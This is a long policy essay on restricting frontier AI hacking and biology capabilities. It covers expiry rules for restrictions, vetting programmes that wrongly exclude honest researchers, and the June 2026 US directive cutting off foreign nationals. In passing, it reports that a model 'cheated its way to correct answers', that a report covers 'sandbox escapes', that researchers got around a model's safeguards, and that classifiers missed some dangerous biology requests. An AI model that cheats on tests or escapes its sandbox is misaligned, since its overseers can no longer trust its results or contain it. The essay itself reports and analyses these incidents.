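The share of flaws repaired depends only on the length of the lead divided by the time it takes to repair half of them, so doubling the hospital's repair speed would help it as much as doubling the lead. Either change would leave it with 100 flaws instead of 141. Sending engineers to slow organisations costs money, but it doesn't require Tomas to wait another four months. A company that asks him to wait for the hospital's sake should be able to show that it is helping the hospital make its repairs.

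### Too short to matter

Restriction can still help when attackers will have the capability within a few months, though some people argue that such a short lead makes it pointless. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn says that Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak did a lot of good before others caught up. The developer thinks that almost anyone with some savings can now run the smaller version of GLM-5.3 day and night, including for harmful purposes. In the calculation above, even 30 days is enough to repair 290 of 1,000 flaws, and a short wait does Tomas little harm.

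The objection is stronger against vetting than against delay. If a company needs six weeks to check an applicant, a 30-day lead ends before the applicant can start using the model. When the lead is very short, the company could more simply withhold the model from everyone while its own staff look for flaws and report them to the people who can fix them. That would also treat Tomas and Mara, the bank's analyst, alike.

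The objection is right once an open-weight model has caught up. Attackers can then use the open model, so refusing Tomas the closed one mostly makes defence harder. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July.

### Temporary rules that stay

A more worrying objection is that temporary restrictions tend to last longer than the reasons for them. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and the other two lasted until 2020. The end dates forced Congress to vote, but the people who used the powers had a strong incentive to ask for more time. An AI company that profits from its customers' head start may also want to extend its restrictions.

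GPT-2 is a counterexample, since OpenAI released it in full after nine months. Current restrictions look less temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the "permanent approach" of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A restriction can also become permanent without anyone extending it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor. If every new model starts a new wait, Tomas will always be half a year behind the bank, even if each restriction is short.

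Anthropic could reply that a new capability is a new danger and justifies a new temporary restriction. That seems right, but the new danger doesn't justify extending the old restriction. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, and misuse calls for the second kind. A company should therefore restrict a named ability, such as writing exploits as well as Mythos Preview does, and make that ability available to everyone once the reason for restricting it is gone, even if it still restricts newer abilities.

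### What an expiry rule would need

An expiry rule needs a trigger, an event that ends the restriction. The obvious trigger is the release of an open-weight model that matches the restricted ability, but whether a model counts as a match depends heavily on the test, as GLM-5.3 shows. It roughly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, while Epoch AI's index put it level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, before Mythos Preview existed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed only 3 of 13 multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, though that was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

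A company should name the tests when it imposes the restriction, state how close a rival has to come for the restriction to end, and let someone else run the comparison. If it picks the test later, it can always find one on which its model is still ahead. It could also release abilities separately. On these results, there is a fair case for letting Tomas write a browser exploit to prove a flaw is real, and a weaker one for letting him automate an attack on a whole network.

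The rule also needs a review date, in case no rival ever meets the trigger or nobody runs the test. For hacking, a first review after 120 days would be reasonable, because most of the calculated benefit comes before then. At the review, the company should publish how many serious flaws its partners have repaired and which organisations are still exposed.

Finally, the restriction should lapse unless the company makes a case for renewing it. The Knight Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that more extraordinary government interventions should require stronger justification. Similarly, a longer restriction should need stronger justification, so a third renewal should require better evidence than the first.

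Letting a restriction lapse because the evidence is poor is less reckless than it may sound, because a company that opens a closed model can monitor what people do with it and restrict it again if they abuse it. It can't take back exploits that people have already written, so it might start with a trial period or a limit on use.

### When nobody can repair the harm in time

The argument for a short restriction is much weaker in biology. Toner's list of preparations includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring outbreaks. Most of this takes years. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record, and billions of people waited longer for a dose. If closing half of the gaps in our pandemic defences takes five years, we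 would close less than 5% of them during a 120-day lead.

It is also unclear when the lead begins and ends. In 2025 Toner thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, but a laboratory trial of that year's models by Hong and colleagues did not show that they helped novices much. AISI warns against applying its estimates for hacking to other subjects.

If an open-weight model catches up in pathogen design, restricting the closed models will achieve little, even though people will be no safer. Protection would then have to come from controls on materials, such as DNA screening, which work whichever model someone has used. Until an open-weight model catches up, the restriction may be justified for many years, but the company shouldn't describe it as temporary. A virologist needs a way to get access now, because she can't reasonably be asked to wait for defences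 that may take most of her career to build.

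## Whom vetting wrongly excludes

A virologist who urgently wants better pandemic defences has to apply for access, and her chances depend largely on where she works. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot directly observe whether she is dangerous, so they check things such as her employer, contract and passport. Each of these criteria leads to some false exclusions, in which people who would have used the capability legitimately are refused.

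### The criteria and who fails them

Some criteria require a business relationship with the company. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, in July 2026 a less restricted service for biologists was open only to "select institutions" with service agreements. These institutions had to ask their account representative for an application, so a laboratory without a representative could not apply.

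By September OpenAI also had a public form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, open to organisations that aren't yet customers. Individuals still can't apply. The organisation also has to agree to cover OpenAI's losses if someone uses its access in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages. A university has lawyers and insurance for this, but a community laboratory, where members pay a monthly fee to share equipment, may have neither.

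The same OpenAI form lists institutional controls: channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The last control suits a two-person laboratory poorly, because that person would have only one colleague to watch. The research must also fit the institution's mission. Students can qualify through "institutionally supervised scientific education", but someone learning biology on her own cannot. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme is more open to small groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that academic, nonprofit and small teams working on pandemic preparedness can apply, and that OpenAI covers the cost of access.

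In cybersecurity, OpenAI asks Daybreak applicants for a professional use case. Students may struggle to provide one, as may many open-source maintainers, who look after freely available software in their spare time. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explicitly invites maintainers, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters (outsiders whom companies pay for reporting flaws). However, individuals can get only Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which includes developing exploits and testing whether systems can be broken into.

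A security firm can support its Red Team application with a recent credit, in its own name, for finding a flaw listed in the public catalogue. A small firm without that or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Tomas, the freelance researcher, could have twenty credits in his own name and still not qualify. He could apply if he registered a company and found one more flaw under its name, but doing so would not make him any more honest.

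Vetting can also exclude people because of their account type. Anthropic gives Red Team Access only to customers on its Enterprise plan or its service for developers. OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak to use a security setting that isn't available on employer-managed accounts. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been a member since April describes being unable to meet this requirement. OpenAI's support staff suggested switching to a personal account, but OpenAI then refused to verify the new account, even though the user had passed the identity check.

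Anthropic also requires most members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. A consultant who has promised clients that nobody else will store their code can't agree to this. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from keeping data. Those with an exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos can now join, but Tomas is unlikely to be able to negotiate one.

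Finally, individual applicants need identity documents. Anthropic requires an original government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie, which raises privacy concerns of its own. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification, but this is a poor measure of how many researchers the rule excludes, because around half of those people are children and few of the rest are likely to be looking for software flaws. A more common problem may be that the software fails to recognise valid documents. Alenezi, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, says that he is a certified bug bounty hunter who works only on authorised targets, and that OpenAI's check of his national ID and passport kept failing. Another user in the thread had trouble on Windows and Android but none on an Apple device, and the choice of device would be an absurd basis for deciding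 who can do security research.

According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an organisation may be ineligible because its main business isn't defensive, because it mostly serves military, intelligence or police customers, because of the legal environment where it operates, or because Anthropic can't confirm who it is. That last reason is about missing evidence, and new or informal groups will have the least evidence to offer.

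### What refused applicants report

Other posts on OpenAI's forum describe refusals that the applicants could neither understand nor correct. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant passed the identity check by Persona, which handles it for OpenAI, but still failed verification. Following a prompt on the website, the applicant retried four or five times, but OpenAI's support staff said that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem* describes a user who remembered passing verification earlier, then found the account ineligible after OpenAI flagged a cybersecurity task. Support would not explain why, and the user cancelled the subscription.

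Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026), a user says that OpenAI withdrew their approval in July only because their paid plan had lapsed, and that verification failed repeatedly after they bought a new one.

These accounts come only from people with a reason to complain, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it couldn't share. But OpenAI has admitted fault in one case. Users in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) lost their access in August and then learned they were ineligible. OpenAI says it removed access from some accounts while correcting an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked the affected users to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

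### 625 honest people for each attacker

Even a fairly accurate check will wrongly reject many people if attackers are rare. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and ten of them are malicious. Suppose also that vetting stops eight of the ten and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else, which is about 5,000 people.

| Applicants | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2 | 8 | 10 |
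| Legitimate | About 94,990 | About 5,000 | 99,990 |

Because of the base-rate problem, vetting excludes about 625 legitimate people for each malicious one it stops. Two attackers get through. More than 99.8% of the people refused are honest, so a refusal is very weak evidence against anyone. A client would be mistaken to avoid Tomas because he lacks Daybreak access.

Whether 625 to one is acceptable depends on how much harm each attacker would do. If H is the harm that vetting prevents by stopping one attacker, and c is the average loss to a wrongly excluded person, vetting prevents more harm than it causes when:

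8 × H > 5,000 × c, or H > 625 × c

Suppose vetting excludes 5,000 security researchers, who each lose $2,000 of work, and stops eight attackers. The researchers lose $10 million in total, so vetting is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $1.25 million of damage per attacker. It is not worthwhile if the attackers are petty criminals who would each do $200,000 of damage. If they are ransomware gangs who would each do $5 million, vetting prevents $40 million of damage and is clearly worthwhile. But if the gangs would still do three-quarters of that damage by switching to an open-weight model, vetting prevents only $10 million and breaks even.

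The benefit of vetting also depends on which attackers get through. If the eight attackers it stops are amateurs who would each do $100,000 of damage, and the two it misses are professionals who would each do $10 million, vetting prevents less than 4% of the total damage.

The result differs for biology because the worst harm is much greater. If each malicious applicant has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic that kills 80 million people, each causes 80 deaths on average, and stopping eight prevents 640. A refused virologist may lose a whole project, so we can raise the average loss to $20,000, or $100 million altogether. Vetting then costs about $156,000 for each death it prevents, while the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million.

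If the chance were one in 100 million, the cost per death would rise to about $15.6 million, and vetting would look slightly too expensive. Nobody can estimate this chance precisely enough to rule out either figure. The calculation also leaves out any deaths caused by delays to the excluded virologists' research. Still, the size of the worst case is a good reason to accept more wrongful exclusions for pathogen design than for routine hacking tools.

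In biology, the two attackers who get through matter more if each is likely to succeed. If each attacker has only a tiny chance of success, reducing their number from ten to two cuts the risk of a pandemic by about 80%. If each has a 50% chance, the same reduction lowers the risk only from 99.9% to 75%. Vetting alone would then be a poor defence, and withholding the capability from everyone would be easier to justify.

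If we compare people's objections one by one, as Scanlon does, the number of people refused matters less than the harm to the person hurt most. A company that accepts the 625 should therefore pay particular attention to the few whose careers depend on access.

### Judging people by their group

An overall error rate of 5% can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90,000 of the applicants have employers and 10,000 work independently. If vetting wrongly rejects 2% of the honest employees and 32% of the honest independents, it still excludes about 5,000 honest people in all, but an honest independent is sixteen times as likely to be rejected as an honest employee.

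The company might defend this by saying independents are riskier on average. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of a group because information about the individual is missing or expensive. It doesn't require prejudice, and the average may be accurate.

Even an accurate group average can be a poor guide to whom to exclude. Suppose four of the ten attackers are independents and six are employees. An independent is then six times as likely as an employee to be malicious, but 9,996 of the 10,000 independents are honest. Refusing every independent would stop four of the attackers and exclude almost 2,500 honest people for each one stopped, four times as many as the original vetting.

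We tolerate some statistical discrimination. Car insurers charge careful 19-year-olds more because other 19-year-olds crash. But a careful young driver can still drive, and her premium falls as she builds a safe driving record. Tomas can't pay extra for Red Team Access, and he could never qualify for it through good conduct as an individual.

In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals includes giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have chosen to live. On this view, a company may start from a group average when it knows nothing else, but it wrongs Tomas if it ignores his ten-year record of reporting flaws responsibly.

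Group averages can also become self-fulfilling. Credits for finding flaws help a firm get access, and access helps it find more flaws. A newcomer without access will find fewer, so she may look less qualified each year even if she started out just as skilled.

### Affiliation and the scientists Anthropic blocked

An employer such as Mara's bank can supervise its staff, and that is a better reason to rely on affiliation than a group average is. OpenAI's biology terms require an approved organisation to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A lone researcher can promise to report his own misuse, but someone misusing the tool is unlikely to keep that promise.

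But institutions don't always notice. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. In December 2025, two Americans who had worked for cybersecurity companies pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks. These cases show that trusted insiders can do serious harm, but not whether they do so more or less often than independents.

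The five biology cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) all involved working scientists. People may also cite these cases as evidence that affiliated researchers misuse access, but Anthropic says it does not claim the scientists intended harm.

One case concerned a grant application for experiments to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the experiments at a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers limited this person to weak, older models, and Anthropic judged that the help from those models was mainly clerical.

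The classifiers did not stop the other three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the researchers described largely medical aims.

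CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* correctly reports the lack of any claim about intent, but wrongly applies to the five cases a remark Anthropic made about laboratory-style tests of its models. Anthropic wrote that such tests are evidence of what a model can do, but cannot show that anyone would use it to develop weapons. It presented the five cases as evidence of what real researchers were trying to do.

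The scientists were in regions that Anthropic doesn't serve, and they got in through resellers or by disguising their location. None of the cases involves a vetted user abusing approved access, so the report can't be used to estimate how often vetted people misuse a model. It does show that a project at a credible institution can still be dangerous. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. In a programme like that, supervision makes matters worse because the supervisors are directing the harmful work.

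The report also doesn't support refusing everyone at a suspect institution. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that classifiers can't reliably identify intent and that only trusted user programmes can offer advanced biological capabilities safely. That is a reasonable argument for vetting, but vetters would have to consider an applicant's project as well as their employer.

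### Remedies for false exclusion

A company can wrongly exclude fewer people by accepting other evidence of what affiliation is supposed to show. One option is sponsorship, in which an established organisation takes responsibility for an outsider. A university's biosafety committee could review a community laboratory's project and supervise its use of the model, and an open-source foundation could do the same for maintainers. Sponsorship provides the supervision that outsiders lack, so it is probably the best option for biology. But a sponsor who may be liable for any misuse will be cautious about whom it accepts, and a student who falls out with her supervisor could lose access.

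Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software, beginning with a few large grants. Maintainers may benefit from the repairs without getting access themselves.

A reference is easier to give than sponsorship because the referee only confirms what she knows about the applicant. Anthropic accepts client references from small testing firms, and it could accept them from individual applicants too. But references would favour well-connected applicants, so a self-taught researcher should be able to offer a public record of reported flaws instead.

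Graded trial access lets people earn trust by using the tool. When an organisation applies for a higher tier, Anthropic already gives it the lower one during the review if it qualifies for that. Anthropic could let Tomas begin with Defense Access and apply for more after six months of monitored work. An attacker could also behave well for six months, but he would have to spend time and money and leave records. The method works better for hacking than for biology, where a legitimate project and the early stages of a dangerous one can look alike for a long time.

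Better screening of requests could spare many people from having to apply for vetting. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety*, which dates from May or earlier, that it planned to replace most account checks with checks on individual requests and wanted very few users to need vetting. The tighter safeguards on its November models suggest that this is still some way off.

An appeal is the obvious remedy for plain mistakes, such as OpenAI's error in August, but people who already have access get more help with mistakes than people who don't. In an approval email that a recipient posted online, Anthropic (2026) offers members a form for contesting a wrongful block and promises to review the case. Refused applicants can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

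Appeals need not take much staff time. In the example of 100,000 applicants, a reviewer who spent half an hour on each of the 5,008 refusals would need about 2,500 hours, or less than two years of one person's work. If the review cleared 4,000 honest people but also let in one attacker, vetting would stop seven attackers and wrongly exclude about 1,000 people, or 143 for each attacker stopped instead of 625.

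On the earlier figures, this is a good trade for hacking, because the 4,000 people recover $8 million of work and even a ransomware gang would do only $5 million of damage. It is a bad trade for biology, where they recover $80 million of work but the extra attacker adds an average of 80 deaths, so the gain is only $1 million per death. A biology reviewer should therefore ask for more evidence than a hacking reviewer does, perhaps from a laboratory visit. If a visit costs $2,000 and a wrongful refusal costs a virologist $20,000, the company has little excuse for not offering the visit.

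## Bans by nationality and country of residence

A laboratory visit can convince a company that a virologist's work is genuine, but it won't help her if the company or its government has ruled out her country. These rules use four criteria: where a user is, where she lives, where she is a citizen, and who owns her employer. The criteria exclude quite different users, though people often treat them as the same. The table assumes a rule aimed at China.

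| Criterion | Someone whom only this criterion excludes | Real rule that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A French engineer visiting Shanghai for a week | OpenAI's and Anthropic's supported-country rules |
| Residence | An American who lives in Shanghai, while on holiday in Ohio | Anthropic's phone-number rule, roughly |
| Citizenship | A Chinese doctoral student who has lived in Toronto for years | The US directive of June 2026, which covered all foreigners |
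| Ownership | A German analyst at a Berlin firm with a Chinese majority owner | Anthropic's rule of September 2025 |

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela without giving reasons. American sanctions probably explain some of the gaps, such as Iran and North Korea. The list doesn't separate free countries from repressive ones, since it includes Afghanistan, Eritrea and Myanmar. It also applies to OpenAI's services in general, so it excludes novelists in Iran as well as the state's hackers.

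Both companies look at physical location. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers that they may have trouble logging in while they travel. Anthropic adds a rough test of residence. Its *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* says users must be in a supported place and have a phone number from one. A determined person can easily get around either test, as the scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report showed.

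In September 2025, Anthropic made ownership a criterion for access after finding that companies from China and other unsupported regions were using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations, wherever they operate, that are controlled through ownership from those regions, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that this was a first for an American AI company.

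Whether a firm is banned can depend on how the word "indirectly" is read. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of the Berlin firm. Multiplying the shares gives 48%, which is under the limit. But in practice the Chinese company controls the holding company and, through it, the Berlin firm. Anthropic's wording seems broad enough to exclude the Berlin firm.

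### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick required a licence before any of them could use either model. He gave no reason but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

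Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so the ban on foreigners led it to switch off both models for everyone that night, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. An identity check would not have solved the problem quickly, because an ordinary American driving licence doesn't show citizenship and roughly half of Americans have no passport.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models). Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, and that this order did not meet that standard.

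There are at least two accounts of why the government acted. The better supported one is that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The other is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the second account comes from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. A senior official, quoted anonymously in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed Anthropic's response to the problems, which the official said had damaged the government's trust.

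If the reason for the ban was the flaw in Fable's safeguards, banning foreigners was a poor remedy, because an American criminal could have exploited the same flaw. If the reason was that a Chinese group had access to Mythos, it made sense to block that group without also cutting off Canadian hospitals.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still working with the government on their access.

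*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. None of these commitments concerns users' nationality. This suggests that the government was mainly worried about the models' security, and that it restricted foreigners because export law was the tool available.

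In the government's defence, it may have believed that it had to act within hours, and it reversed the order in less than three weeks. An emergency can justify a crude measure for a short time. But the government could have ordered Anthropic to suspend the models for everyone, which would have had the same effect without singling out foreigners.

### How telling someone something becomes an export

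The directive could apply to a foreigner in Boston because American law sometimes treats sharing information with a foreigner inside the country as exporting it. The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Under these rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an engineer in Ohio shows an Indian colleague the plans for a controlled machine tool, he has exported them to India, and his employer may need a licence beforehand.

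Lutnick's letter used the term "foreign person", which under the regulations excludes permanent residents and refugees, whereas Anthropic wrote of "any foreign national". If Lutnick meant the legal definition, more than 12 million people with green cards were never covered. But the letter was broader than Anthropic's summary in also requiring a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide", which, read literally, includes exports to an American working in Paris.

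It is unclear whether the deemed-export rule applies to a model that people use over the internet, because the model's parameters stay on American servers and only its answers reach the user. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says it is open to debate whether existing law treats such access as an export. Earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, suggests that it is not one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

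The comparison with renting computers is imperfect because a model sends the user answers. An answer containing the detailed design of a controlled machine might well count as technology, while a cooking recipe would not. On that reading, the government could control some answers but not the whole model.

The rule would also be hard for customers to follow. As Mondaq points out, a foreign employee or contractor might use a controlled model without knowing it, because a company's internal software sends her requests to it automatically. An American firm with one Canadian programmer would have to trace where every tool she uses sends her requests.

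### Why a government might exclude foreigners

The best argument for such bans is that some states can force people to help them. Anthropic argues that companies controlled by authoritarian states may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. This argument doesn't assume bad intentions, since even an honest manager in Shanghai may have no way to refuse.

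That is a good reason to consider ownership and location, and a weaker one to consider citizenship. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support intelligence work, though lawyers disagree about whether it binds citizens who live abroad. Officials can also threaten relatives in China. So a Chinese student in Toronto may be under some pressure that a Canadian student isn't. The June directive also excluded Danes, to whom none of this applies.

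Anthropic also defends its ownership rule on the grounds that Chinese firms might use its models to compete with American and allied companies. Preventing this may be a legitimate goal of trade policy, but it isn't a safety reason, and people who lose access because of it should be told that.

Governments also point out that they can't easily punish foreigners who misuse a tool. This is true of many people abroad, but the difficulty depends more on where someone is than on citizenship, since the FBI can arrest a Chinese student in Boston but not an American in Moscow.

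### Who loses most

Citizenship is weak evidence of what someone intends to do, and relying on it is a form of statistical discrimination. Tomas, the freelancer, could at least register a company, but people usually get their citizenship at birth and can't change it without years of residence, if at all.

Bans may do the most damage to the people whom hostile states attack. Suppose Leila left Iran and now runs computer security in Berlin for other exiles, whom Iranian state hackers try to spy on. A ban on Iranian citizens would take a defensive tool away from her. It would barely slow the hackers, who work in paid teams and can get false papers or an open-weight model. The ban would therefore fail in the kind of case it was meant for. Nobody seems to have counted people in Leila's position, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

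A ban based on country of residence would not affect Leila, but it would exclude her friends who stayed in Iran. The risk of giving them access is harder to judge, because the state could seize their accounts along with their computers. A fair compromise might be to let them use a tool that finds flaws in their own phones but doesn't write exploits.

Defenders in allied countries are the other large group that these bans exclude. A hospital in Lyon runs much of the same software as a hospital in Chicago, so when a French engineer finds and reports a flaw, it gets repaired in both. Excluding her therefore makes Americans less safe too, which matters even to someone who cares only about Americans.

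### Compatriots and strangers

Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether a government may care more about its own citizens than about foreigners. Cosmopolitans hold that everyone's interests count equally, wherever they were born. Joseph Carens's *Aliens and Citizens* (1987) compares citizenship of a rich democracy to feudal privilege, because people inherit it and it greatly improves their chances in life. Nationalists such as David Miller, in *On Nationality* (1995), answer that members of a nation owe each other more than they owe outsiders, much as members of a family do, though Miller thinks that outsiders' interests still count.

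Suppose a ban prevents $30 million of damage in the United States but causes $120 million of extra damage to hospitals elsewhere, because their defenders have lost a tool. A cosmopolitan, who weighs everyone's losses equally, rejects the ban. A nationalist who gives Americans' losses five times as much weight accepts it, because the American benefit then counts as $150 million. But if foreign defenders would also have used the tool to prevent $10 million of damage in the United States, the net American benefit is only $20 million. Five times that is $100 million, which is less than $120 million, so this nationalist should also reject the ban.

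Most nationalists also distinguish between failing to help someone and harming them. A father may pay for his own child's education and not a stranger's, but he may not steal the stranger's books. A foreigner who never had access to Mythos has gone without help, which a nationalist can accept fairly easily. Cutting off a foreign customer overnight, when her work already depends on the model, is closer to harming her.

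Thomas Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) argues that the demands of justice arise between people who live under the same state, which makes and enforces laws in their name. A foreign engineer at Anthropic can't vote, but she obeys American laws and pays American taxes, so on this view she seems to have a better claim to equal treatment than someone in Beijing. If so, the ban on foreigners inside the United States was the harder part of the directive to justify, even on a theory that gives borders great moral weight.

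Robert Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) takes a middle position that seems right for this case. He argues that we have duties to everyone and divide the work by making each state responsible for its own people, as a hospital assigns patients to doctors. A doctor may put her own patients first, but if a patient's doctor is absent or dangerous, the others have to step in. France can look after the hospital in Lyon, at least to some extent. Iran won't protect Leila, so other countries have more reason to help her than to help an average foreigner, but a ban by citizenship helps her less.

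### The convention against racial discrimination

The main treaty on this subject, the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (1965), gives people like Leila less protection than one might expect. It prohibits distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, but its first article exempts a state's distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, which is the kind the June directive made.

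The exemption has limits. In 2004 the UN committee that monitors the treaty advised that treating people differently based on citizenship is discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. This standard is close to the proportionality test. The committee's advice carries weight but doesn't bind states.

The International Court of Justice took a narrower view in a case that Qatar brought against the United Arab Emirates, which had ordered Qataris to leave in 2017. In 2021 the judges ruled by 11 votes to 6 that "national origin" does not include a person's current nationality. On the court's reading, the treaty would probably not cover a rule against Chinese citizens, while the committee would ask whether the rule was proportionate. A rule against people of Chinese origin, including those who have become Americans, would clearly breach the treaty unless a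 court accepted a very unusual defence.

The treaty binds states, but it requires them to stop racial discrimination by private organisations. So a company that treats a Chinese surname or birthplace as a warning sign could create a problem for its government as well as itself.

### Named institutions and whole peoples

When Lutnick let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, he stopped using nationality as the test for the people covered by the decision. The letter, which Reddie quotes, removed the licence requirement for the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. An Indian analyst at a listed power company therefore got access that an American at an unlisted one did not. Approval depended on the institution being able to supervise its staff, and had the advantages and drawbacks of any approved-customer list.

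A government can also exclude specific institutions by name. The US Commerce Department already does this with its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It added the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. An organisation on such a list can dispute the evidence against it, but a person excluded for being Chinese has no such recourse, because her exclusion isn't based on evidence about her in particular.

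A list of suspect institutions can miss spies who work for an institution that isn't on it. Suppose 2,000 citizens of a hostile state who live abroad apply for access, and ten of them work for its intelligence service. The list stops four of the ten and also excludes 40 honest people. A ban on all citizens of that state stops eight, because two have another country's passport, and excludes all 1,990 honest applicants. The ban stops four more spies than the list but excludes 1,950 more honest people, or about 488 for each additional spy. Vetting all 2,000 individually might well do better than either.

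An ownership rule lies between the two. It excludes front companies that nobody has named yet, as long as the owner is visible, and doesn't affect the Chinese student in Toronto. But it still excludes many harmless firms, and an intelligence service can evade it by using a local owner.

The newest American export rule, which BIS released in November 2026 to limit remote access to advanced chips, relies on ownership. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, so the rule doesn't affect small customers. It doesn't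 cover the use of finished models, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that it also removed an earlier control on the parameters of the most advanced models.

Unlike the June directive, the new rule uses a published criterion to identify the companies it targets, and the public has 60 days to comment. A firm can therefore find out in advance whether the rule covers it and argue for a different criterion, though the rule may still be unfair to some of the companies it covers.

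### Allies look for other suppliers

The June directive showed people outside the United States that a decision in Washington could cut off their access to a model overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that this strengthened the case for "AI sovereignty", the idea that a country should be able to build or run important models itself. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France a few days later, but RUSI says that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

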